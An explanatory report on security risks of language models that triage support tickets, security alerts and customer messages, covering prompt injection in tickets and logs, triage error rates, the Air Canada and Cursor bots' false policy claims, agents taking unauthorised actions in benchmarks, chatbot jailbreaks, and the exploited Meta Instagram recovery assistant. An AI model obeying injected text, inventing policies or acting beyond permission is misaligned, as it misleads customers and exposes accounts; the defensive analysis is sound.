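# Security risks of language models that triage tickets, alerts and customer messages

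## How language models sort tickets, alerts and customer messages

Triage means deciding what an incoming item is, how urgent it is, and who or what should handle it. Companies triage support tickets, security alerts, bug reports and customer messages, and many now give part of this work to a large language model (LLM). An LLM is trained on text and writes a continuation of the input it is given. In triage, the continuation may be a label, a summary, a reply to the customer, or a command that another program carries out.

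Organisations use language models for triage mainly because of volume. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts, can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a negligible fraction are real compromises. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, estimates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts.

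Much of the text these models read comes from strangers, some of whom want the model to make a wrong decision. For example, a thief may want a password reset on somebody else's account, and an intruder wants the alert about the intrusion closed.

### The path of a support ticket

Volcano Engine, the public cloud platform of the Chinese company ByteDance, receives thousands of support tickets a day. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe TickIt, the system that picks out the tickets needing urgent attention. Each ticket opens a chat between the customer and a human support analyst. TickIt follows the chat without taking part and analyzes it again after every new exchange, because customers often mention the important detail late.

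For each analysis, the software assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives. The prompt contains a role for the model (a meticulous expert on the platform), an instruction to reason before answering, a few worked examples, and an output format that other software can parse. The model then assigns the conversation to a category such as system failure, customer complaint or asset loss, or to "Others" if none fits. Tickets marked "Others" wait for the next message.

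For a ticket in a serious category, the software also checks whether the same problem has already been escalated, so that fifty customers reporting one outage do not produce fifty calls to the same engineer. The model writes a short description of the problem, and the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then compares this embedding with those of tickets already escalated. New system failures go to on-call engineers, and new angry complaints go to customer managers. The customer's words therefore influence both the category and the match with earlier tickets, and a false match could keep a new problem from reaching the team responsible.

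Other systems use much simpler prompts. In *TeleDoCTR* (2026), a troubleshooting system for telecommunications, the routing prompt consists of a role, one sentence asking which team should solve the ticket, and the ticket's text.

### The path of a security alert

Security alerts need more investigation, because an alert alone rarely shows whether anything is wrong. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou presented an assistant for this work in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, at a workshop of the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. They designed it after researchers had worked as entry-level analysts in a university's security operations center (SOC). The assistant is an agent, which is an LLM that can call tools, or functions such as a log search. The software runs each call, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model choose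 the next step. The model is gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, and it runs on the SOC's own machines so that sensitive logs stay inside the network.

One real alert reported that an internal computer had contacted an outside address over an encrypted connection. The traffic matched the signature of a command-and-control domain, a server from which attackers steer infected machines. The agent proceeded as follows:

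1. It searched Splunk, a log platform, for traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the domain on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many malware scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the numerical address behind it.
3. It queried Microsoft Sentinel, another log platform, for the internal address of the computer.
4. It used the network's address-assignment records to find the device name.
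5. It found the device's owner in the organisation's directory.
6. It wrote a report with the evidence attached, concluded that the computer was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

A human analyst then reads the report and decides whether to accept it or send the agent back with further instructions.

Limited evidence suggests that this saves time. Two researchers worked eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant. The published timings add up to about 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the assistant, a saving of a little over a third, though the paper gives roughly 40%. The saving depended heavily on which method the researchers used first. It was more than half on the four tickets they did by hand first, but only about 4% on the four they did with the assistant first. The people running the test had also built the tool, a bias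 that Banstola and colleagues acknowledge.

In their most instructive case, the agent misjudged an alert about a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. The agent relied on the alert's signature and on VirusTotal, classified the traffic as malicious, and recommended isolating the host and blocking the outside address. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself. The outside visitor had requested an ordinary image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", which resembles a database function. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive, meaning an alert raised on harmless activity. A few characters in an outside request had led to the wrong verdict, even though nobody had tried to deceive the agent.

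### Four degrees of authority

The harm from such a mistake depends on how the organisation uses the model's output. In the university's SOC, the model only makes suggestions, so an error takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, as long as the analyst checks the suggestion. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, considers an analyst who trusts a tool too readily a bigger risk than a bad tool.

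A model with the authority to label assigns a category, a priority or a queue, and other software acts on the label without waiting for a person. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) assigns illustrative penalties to the possible outcomes for a support ticket: 0 for a correct route, 1 for handing the ticket to a human sorter, and 5 for a wrong route, which causes delay and double work. If *p* is the probability that the label is right, the expected penalty for automatic routing is (1 − *p*) × 5, which is no higher than the penalty for human sorting when *p* is at least 0.80. If the penalty for a mistake is 1,000 times the penalty for a human check, *p* must be at least 0.999.

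Labels can also trigger actions. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that grades alerts from low to critical in a format ready for automated response software. A label that closes an alert ends the investigation and may leave a break-in undetected.

A model with the authority to reply writes to the customer directly. A wrong answer may lead the customer to spend money or miss a deadline, and a reply may also disclose another person's data. Systems of this kind can usually pass cases to a human. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents that handle queries on their own and fall back on staff when confidence is low. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for an agent's hand-offs.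 Recall is the share of cases needing a hand-off that got one, so with recall just above 90%, nearly one in ten customers who needed a hand-off would not get one.

A model with the authority to act can make changes outside the conversation, such as issuing a refund, resetting a password or running a command. An error can then do as much harm as the tool permits, up to the loss of an account, as in the Instagram takeovers through Meta's support assistant. Models with this authority also offer the largest savings. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a production system that operates the support software itself when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves the step to a human operator. In a trial with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system cut operators' active time by 39% without lowering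 the quality of support.

All these thresholds need a confidence score that reflects how likely the model is to be right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) concludes that the tendency to escalate differs between models and that organisations should measure it before deployment. Gupta found that every prompted LLM tested was overconfident. GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence on every ticket but labelled 46% correctly. These were small and mostly older models, given the category names and at most 24 examples, so their accuracy figures should not be used to judge current systems. Attackers make confidence scores less reliable still, because a score calibrated on ordinary tickets reflects how often the model errs on those tickets, while an attacker looks for an unusual one on which the model is both confident and wrong.

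### Instructions and data in one stream

Software splits a prompt into word fragments called tokens, which the model receives as a sequence. The company's instructions, the customer's message and the results of tool calls are all in that one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to compute a likely next token.

Older kinds of software can keep commands separate from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares LLMs with databases. A developer can send a query and a user's entry to a database separately, and the database will then never execute the entry as a command. LLMs have no equivalent. Telephone networks once had the same weakness, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Control signals travelled on the same channel as voices, so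 a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. A redesigned network, standard from the 1980s, fixed this by giving control signals a separate channel.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting delimiters around the customer's text, labelling it as data, or telling the model not to obey anything inside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these practices as useful but not as a hard security boundary. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) alters the model itself. It rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so that the same word has different representations in instructions and in data. The altered models resisted prompt injection better in benchmark tests, but this doesn't guarantee that they will resist it in any particular message.

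Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the wishes of the text's author instead of those of the operator, the organisation running the system. In direct prompt injection, the author is the person using the model, such as a customer typing to a support chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in data that the model reads for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV directing the screening model to approve it. According to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also distinguishes these two types. In triage, the same text can be a direct injection when a customer types it into a chatbot and an indirect one when it is in a ticket that a model later summarises for staff. The employee who reads the summary may never see the injected text.

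Text can also mislead a model without giving it any instruction. A cover story is a false but plausible explanation placed in the evidence, such as a note that a suspicious program belongs to scheduled maintenance. Separating instructions from data would not prevent this, because the model is supposed to consider the data.

The harm an attacker can do depends on the model's tools. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text a model reads can do anything the model's tools can do.

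### Fields that outsiders write

Everyone recognises a ticket as a stranger's text. Log entries look like the organisation's own records, but many of them contain strings that a visitor chose. The main places are these:

- Ticket bodies, chat messages and attachments, which the customer, or anyone posing as one, writes in full.
- Fields in web forms, such as a name, a company or a comment. Many forms accept entries from visitors without an account.
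- Email headers, including the subject line and the sender's display name.
- Browser names. A browser sends a description of itself with each request, and the web server commonly logs it. Any program can send any description it likes.
- Attempted usernames. A login system may record the name typed in a failed attempt even when no such account exists.
- Requested web addresses and filenames, such as the image name that misled the university's assistant.

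An outsider can therefore put words into a security log just by failing to log in. The context an agent gathers later can also contain outsiders' text. For example, Banstola and colleagues' assistant can consult Google search results and domain registration records, and the owner of a suspicious domain may have supplied the contents of both.

### The two kinds of error

Triage can fail by sending harmless items to people, which wastes their time, or by wrongful closure, in which the model marks a real attack or a valid request as needing no action. For security alerts, *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) explains that a false positive left open merely stays in the human queue, whereas a missed threat may leave an intruder at work. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review. A customer whose valid request disappears will probably complain to the support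 desk, but nobody complains when an alert is closed.

Overall accuracy, the share of items that a system labels correctly, hides this difference when attacks are rare. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. A program that closes every alert is 99.9% accurate, though it misses every attack. A model that closes 95% of the false alerts and 10% of the real ones is only about 95% accurate, though it leaves nine of the ten real alerts open.

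| Policy | False alerts left for people | Real attacks lost per day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 0 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Send everything to people | 9,990 | 0 | 0.1% |
| The model | about 500 | 1 | about 95% |

The model is less accurate than the program that closes everything, but it is far more useful. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert and works an eight-hour shift, the model cuts the number of analysts needed from about 208 to about 11. It also misses one attack a day, or 365 a year. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the team did before. A team that could investigate only a tenth of its alerts, chosen at random, was already missing about nine in ten attacks.

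The two numbers to ask for are therefore the share of false alerts the model closes and the share of real attacks it closes with them. The 10% in the example is optimistic compared with current measurements. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that a model closing about 90% of false positives also closed a third to a half of the alerts in which it could see an attack. The five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of attack alerts.

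Test results also depend on the share of alerts that are attacks. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 225 of the 1,247 alerts (18%) were attacks, so a model that closed every alert would have scored only 82%. A real queue has far more harmless alerts for each attack, so a much smaller share of the alerts the same model passed on would be real. In the worked example, about one in 57 would be real, and a person who has dismissed fifty in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

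One response is to set a limit on missed attacks that a system must meet before it is used, instead of averaging those misses with other errors. Chen and colleagues worked with alerts from a large company's SOC and let an LLM revise its own written triage guide. They accepted a guide only if it missed none of the attacks among 100 past alerts, and sent the alerts to people if no guide passed. On later alerts, the guides caught every attack in three of four scenarios but only 81% in the fourth, so passing the test did not guarantee that a guide would catch every later attack. The company's analysts had labeled the alerts during their ordinary work, so any attack they missed themselves would count as harmless in these figures.

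### How widely organisations use such systems

No large independent survey among the 2026 sources measures LLM triage separately, so its extent has to be inferred from broader figures. The closest is a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, with 444 responses from people working in security operations. Crowley reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The question covers every kind of machine learning, so the share using an LLM for triage must be lower than 79%, possibly much lower.

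In a representative US Census Bureau survey cited in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32% of the workforce covered by the survey. Of the firms using AI, 41% applied it in IT.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 customer service leaders in April and May 2026 and found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while total budgets had grown by 2%. The leaders still named live chat and phone as their most valuable channels, but expected generative AI chatbots to take first place within two years.

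The available figures on how much authority organisations give AI come from a company with an interest in the answer. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* found that 57% of security teams using AI require a human to review every verdict before closure. In 44% of teams, the AI recommends actions for a person to carry out, and another 13% restrict it to reading. The rest let it act automatically, with 30% allowing only low-risk actions and 13% allowing medium-risk ones as well. None reported giving the AI full autonomy without supervision.

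## How Air Canada's and Cursor's support bots misled customers without an attack

A support bot that can only write replies can still cost a customer money, even if nobody is trying to deceive it. In 2022, the airline Air Canada's bot answered ordinary customer questions with confident but false claims about company rules. The support bot at Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, did the same in 2025.

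### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt visited Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims made after the journey.

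Moffatt bought outbound and return tickets for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt then took the dispute to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never submitted the relevant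 ones.

Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers found a duty of care in the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. On negligence, the airline could not explain why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer could not know which part was accurate.

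The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. Based on the listed prices, the damages should have been $670.88, but two of the sums in the decision are off by $10 each.

The decision does not establish that the chatbot was an LLM. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An older, scripted chatbot could have given the same answer if an employee had entered the wrong policy. The case is evidence about who pays for a chatbot's mistakes, but not about how often language models make them.

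### A login policy that Cursor did not have

In April 2025, Cursor users found that switching devices logged them out. When they asked customer support about it, an AI bot replied. Fortune reported that its email, signed "Sam", described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the invented policy limited each subscription to a single device.

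The company corrected the answer on Reddit, where customers had been complaining. eWeek says co-founder Michael Truell posted the correction, blaming "a front-line AI support bot", and later traced the logouts to a security update. AI Global Tech (2025), reposting an Ars Technica report, says the correction came three hours after moderators had locked the discussion and removed the original post. The news site Particle, in *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, adds that the company refunded affected users and began labelling AI-generated support replies.

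It is unclear how many customers left. Fortune described a wave of cancellations, whereas eWeek reported only that some users had threatened to cancel. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says the incident "reportedly" led to cancellations, and none of the three sources gives a number.

Most coverage treated this as a hallucination, a false output that a model presents as fact, but it was also a triage error. Customers reported a real fault and the bot classified it as intended behaviour, which amounts to wrongly closing a valid request. The explanation was plausible because many software companies do limit how many devices a subscriber can use. A customer who accepted it would have had no reason to report the fault again.

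### Testing the same request many times

Anysphere's bot might have answered a test question about logouts correctly and still misled customers, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a system handles a certain request correctly with probability 0.9. A single test will probably succeed, but the probability that eight independent tests all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If 1,000 customers make the request, about 100 will get a wrong result.

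The most widely used test of this kind of reliability is tau-bench, short for tool-agent-user benchmark, from the customer-service software company Sierra. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates support desks for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer. The agent under test talks with the customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to read and change a database.

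In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order. The shop's policy allows a return or an exchange but not both, and the customer wants whichever saves more money. To pass, the agent must mention both possible savings, $54.04 and $41.64, and must change the database only by recording the return of the bottle. The conversation can otherwise take any course.

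Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the attempts. For example, an agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts has six all-successful pairs out of ten, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 0.6. Programmers often use a more generous measure, pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. This suits code because programmers can use tests to find the version that works, but a customer usually gets only one answer.

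In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop's tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. These scores are far out of date, but they show that the calculation with 0.9 can't be applied to an average score. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%. It was much higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time.

This matters to a company deciding what to automate. Two agents might each succeed 90% of the time. If the first has a 90% chance on every kind of request, its pass^8 is 43%. If the second always succeeds on nine kinds of request and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The company can make the second agent dependable by sending the tenth kind of request to staff, but this wouldn't work for the first agent because it can fail on any kind.

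### Scores in 2026

Sierra has since added a telecoms support desk, and in 2026 it released a third version of the benchmark. According to Sierra, that version added voice conversations and a search through company documents, and corrected some of the older tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the new document test, which simulates a bank's support desk. The bank has 698 documents on its products and internal procedures. The average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policies and the card's history require the agent to cancel it instead.

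The banking test was hard for the models available when it launched in March 2026, but scores have since doubled. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports results for later models. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* reports newer results from its own runs of the test, which are not exactly comparable with Sierra's.

| Results on the banking test | Best model | One attempt | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
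| Sierra, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, start of December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | no figure |

GPT-5.5's two scores imply that, after solving a task once, it had about a 55% chance of solving it on all of the next three attempts (20.6 divided by 37.4). Searching for documents was only part of the difficulty. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the necessary documents, the best one solved only about 40% of the tasks. Sierra also found that many models took the correct actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

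Models do much better on the older support-desk tests, where the agent receives the policy and the tools at the start. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese version of these tests, on which Claude Fable 5 averaged 90.7% on airline tasks, 84.5% on shop tasks and 99.4% on telecoms tasks. These are averages of three attempts, not pass^k (the chance of succeeding in all k attempts at a task). If attempts at the same task are independent, the airline average is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere between 46% and 91%, while the telecoms average implies at least 95%.

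Yano and colleagues also found errors in the original benchmark. About 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and no stated preference, so the agent could pass only by guessing the right one. The scoring software also discarded attempts in which the agent repeatedly gave an empty reply, instead of counting them as failures. This raised the airline score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 28.7% to 93.3%. The scoring error made little difference to the strongest models, but the invalid tasks had lowered their scores.

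Because of such errors, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. They gave each task five times to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They set randomness to zero where a model allowed it, but results still varied. They attribute this to causes such as rounding in arithmetic and server load. Reliability on these tasks improved moderately over the two years, but less than accuracy did. Rewording a request without changing its meaning still caused some models to fail.

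More encouragingly, recent models' confidence matched their success rates better than older models' did, which makes it more practical to let them hand difficult cases to staff. The newest models also broke the company's rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

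The original tau-bench would be a poor test for the errors that Air Canada's and Cursor's support bots made, because it checks whether the agent's replies contain the required facts but not whether they contain anything false. An agent could make the right change to the database, mention the right prices, invent a refund policy, and still pass.

### Who bears the loss

The tribunal made Air Canada pay, but its decision has limited legal force. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says the decision created no new law and does not bind courts in England and Wales, though an English court would probably reason similarly. PYMNTS treats the ruling as establishing that companies are liable for whatever their AI systems state, but this is an overstatement because Moffatt had to prove negligence, reasonable reliance and a loss. Air Canada offered no evidence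 of testing or supervision, so the decision also leaves open how much of either would have counted as reasonable care.

A German court went further in June 2026, in a case about Google's AI-written search summaries, which had described two publishers as running scams. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources, much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's argument about the link in the chatbot's reply.

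China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* describes a user who asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The app then generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if its answer proved wrong. The court dismissed the user's claim for damages, holding that the promise did not express the provider's intention and that the provider had to take reasonable measures to improve accuracy but did not have to guarantee it.

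The Hangzhou decision is compatible with the one against Air Canada. The app's provider had no special knowledge of the university, whereas Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that a company may be liable if a customer reasonably relied on its chatbot's answer, even if the chatbot had no authority to waive a fee. This argument would be much weaker for a customer who had manipulated the chatbot, because they could hardly claim to have been misled. Fast Company recounts one such case from 2023, in which a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its sales bot to agree to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar.

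The company that deploys a chatbot may be able to pass some of the cost to others. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that contracts can divide the risk between the business, its customer and the AI supplier. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London introduced insurance in May 2025 for claims by people harmed by a faulty AI product. But Moffatt spent over a year recovering about $800, and many losses from a wrong answer are too small to be worth a legal dispute, so the customer bears them.

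European data protection law addresses automated decisions more than wrong answers. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article as adopted makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the article.

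A false statement about a fare is probably not a decision in this sense. Automatically refusing a refund is one, although a small refund may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Closing someone's bank account would be a much clearer case. The right to compensation for damage that an infringement causes comes from Article 82 of the same regulation.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026, more than a year after Cursor's bot signed its emails "Sam". Disclosure might have made Cursor's customers more sceptical of the supposed policy. It would probably not have helped Moffatt, who was using a chatbot on a website and still had no reason to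 think its answer less reliable than the rest of the site.

### Disputed stories about hijacked bots

Individual cases can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because companies rarely publish how many conversations their bots handle correctly. Some of the most popular stories may not be true. In spring 2026, social media posts claimed that people were using the support bots of McDonald's and Chipotle as free coding assistants. Fast Company reported that the McDonald's posts all used the same image as proof. A single unnamed source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were believed to be fraudulent.

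Accounts conflict on whether Chipotle's bot, Pepper, could write code. A company spokesperson, Sally Evans, said that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers got code from Pepper. By its account, one developer worked out how to reach the bot without using Chipotle's website, another connected it to a coding program, and Chipotle then changed its system to stop them. The original screenshot could be fake even if this later access was real.

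There is better evidence that users got around the restrictions on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Fast Company reports that researchers obtained a list of places to get dangerous chemicals and ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. Reporters who tried Rufus themselves had less success. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes how they got an answer about the differences between two types of computer processor, which is arguably a shopping question, but failed with most of their other attempts. Their results give little support to the word "easily" in the headline. Amazon replaced Rufus with a new assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), and these results may not apply to it.

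## Meta's support assistant and the 20,225 Instagram accounts

The support bots at Air Canada and Cursor could mislead customers but not change their accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let its AI support tools take action on accounts, including starting a password reset. In spring 2026, thieves used one of these tools to take over Instagram accounts belonging to as many as 20,225 people.

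### Why Meta automated account recovery

Meta had faced complaints about stolen accounts for years. In March 2024, a coalition of state attorneys general asked the company for immediate action on account takeovers and lockouts (Dissent, 2024, *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*). Recovering an account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

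Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced that the company was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook, and said that the success rate of hacked account recovery had risen by more than 30% in relative terms in the US and Canada that year. Meta gave no starting rate, so the rise could have been, for example, from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. The assistant was still in testing, so it can explain little of the improvement.

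Meta released the assistant widely in March (Meta, 2026). It could report scams, change privacy and profile settings, and reset passwords, usually responding in under five seconds. Meta offered these actions on Facebook first, and in late May its *Customer support* page still described them as "coming soon to Instagram". However, Meta had already begun offering the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram.

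The tool the thieves used was probably part of this limited release. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, calls it High Touch Support and describes it as an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. SecurityWeek quotes the same description from Meta's letter to Maine's attorney general.

### How a stranger received the reset link

In an ordinary password reset, the software sends a link to the email address already on the account. Anyone who can open that mailbox can choose a new password, so the link works as proof of identity only if it goes to that address.

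High Touch Support let locked-out users request a password reset link by giving an email address. The software should have rejected the request if that address differed from the one on the account. According to Meta, a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from checking this properly, so it sent links to addresses that didn't match. A stranger who received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had enabled two-factor authentication.

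A video the hackers released suggests a slightly different sequence. As Krebs on Security describes it, the attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account, and the assistant sent a one-time code to that address. If an attacker can add an address first, checking that the reset link goes to an address on the account won't stop the attack. The software must therefore also require proof of account ownership before it adds an address.

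The support process seems to have considered the requester's location too, because the attackers made their connections appear to come from near the owner's home. A familiar location is weak evidence that the requester owns the account, since many other people live in the same area and widely available software can disguise where a connection comes from. An unfamiliar location can still be a useful warning sign.

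### Six weeks of takeovers

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. Misuse may have begun earlier, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

Some hackers wanted money. Short usernames sell for high prices, and the hackers behind the video said they had taken names worth more than half a million dollars. Others wanted publicity, and on the last weekend of May intruders posted pro-Iranian material on the accounts of John Bentivegna, the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, and the Obama White House, which had been dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed the hack of the White House account but disputed that the intruders had used this method, according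 to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Meta said in its March launch announcement that a separate AI system had prevented one such takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Disguising the location would have removed the first of these signs. That may partly explain why the thefts continued for so long, but Meta did not explain the delay in its notice.

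The number of victims is uncertain. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents, seen by the New York Times, that put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000, of which about 20,000 were breached. Meta reported 20,225 accounts to Maine, counting those where the tool had reset the password, the owner had no second login check, and an unauthorised person had probably got in. Meta calls this kind of count an upper bound because some people who used the tool were the real owners.

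The internal documents also record that more than 3,500 accounts had their usernames taken over and changed. These changes are stronger evidence of theft, because people recovering their own accounts have little reason to rename them. Thieves therefore probably entered between about 3,500 and 20,225 accounts. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, they had looked at, but they could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth.

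### Two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof at login besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it had stopped the thieves. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported on 3 June that attackers were getting around it and had targeted a protected account belonging to the app researcher Jane Manchun Wong.

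The better evidence indicates that 2FA protected accounts from takeover. Meta said in its notice that a stranger could log in after a reset only if the owner had not enabled 2FA. The hackers who released the video also said that their method failed on protected accounts, and they had no obvious reason to understate what it could do. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not taken them over.

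This probably explains the conflict, because an owner who saw an unexpected reset could easily conclude that 2FA had failed too. It may also explain part of the gap between the 34,000 affected accounts and the 20,000 breached ones. But Meta's total of 20,225 is not evidence that 2FA worked, because Meta excluded protected accounts from it.

Instagram's login software required the second code regardless of what had happened in the support chat, so the protection did not depend on the AI tool working correctly.

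### Whether the fix worked

On 1 June, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone announced that the company had resolved the issue. Several hacking channels also said that day that the method had stopped working, according to extracts from a 404 Media report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*. The next day, however, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority reported a claim by some developers that Meta had removed only the button for opening the support chat and had left the service behind it exposed.

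According to Meta's more specific notice, on 31 May the company disabled the tool, removed the vulnerable code from its live systems, and cancelled every reset link the code had generated. It also required a security check for every potentially affected account.

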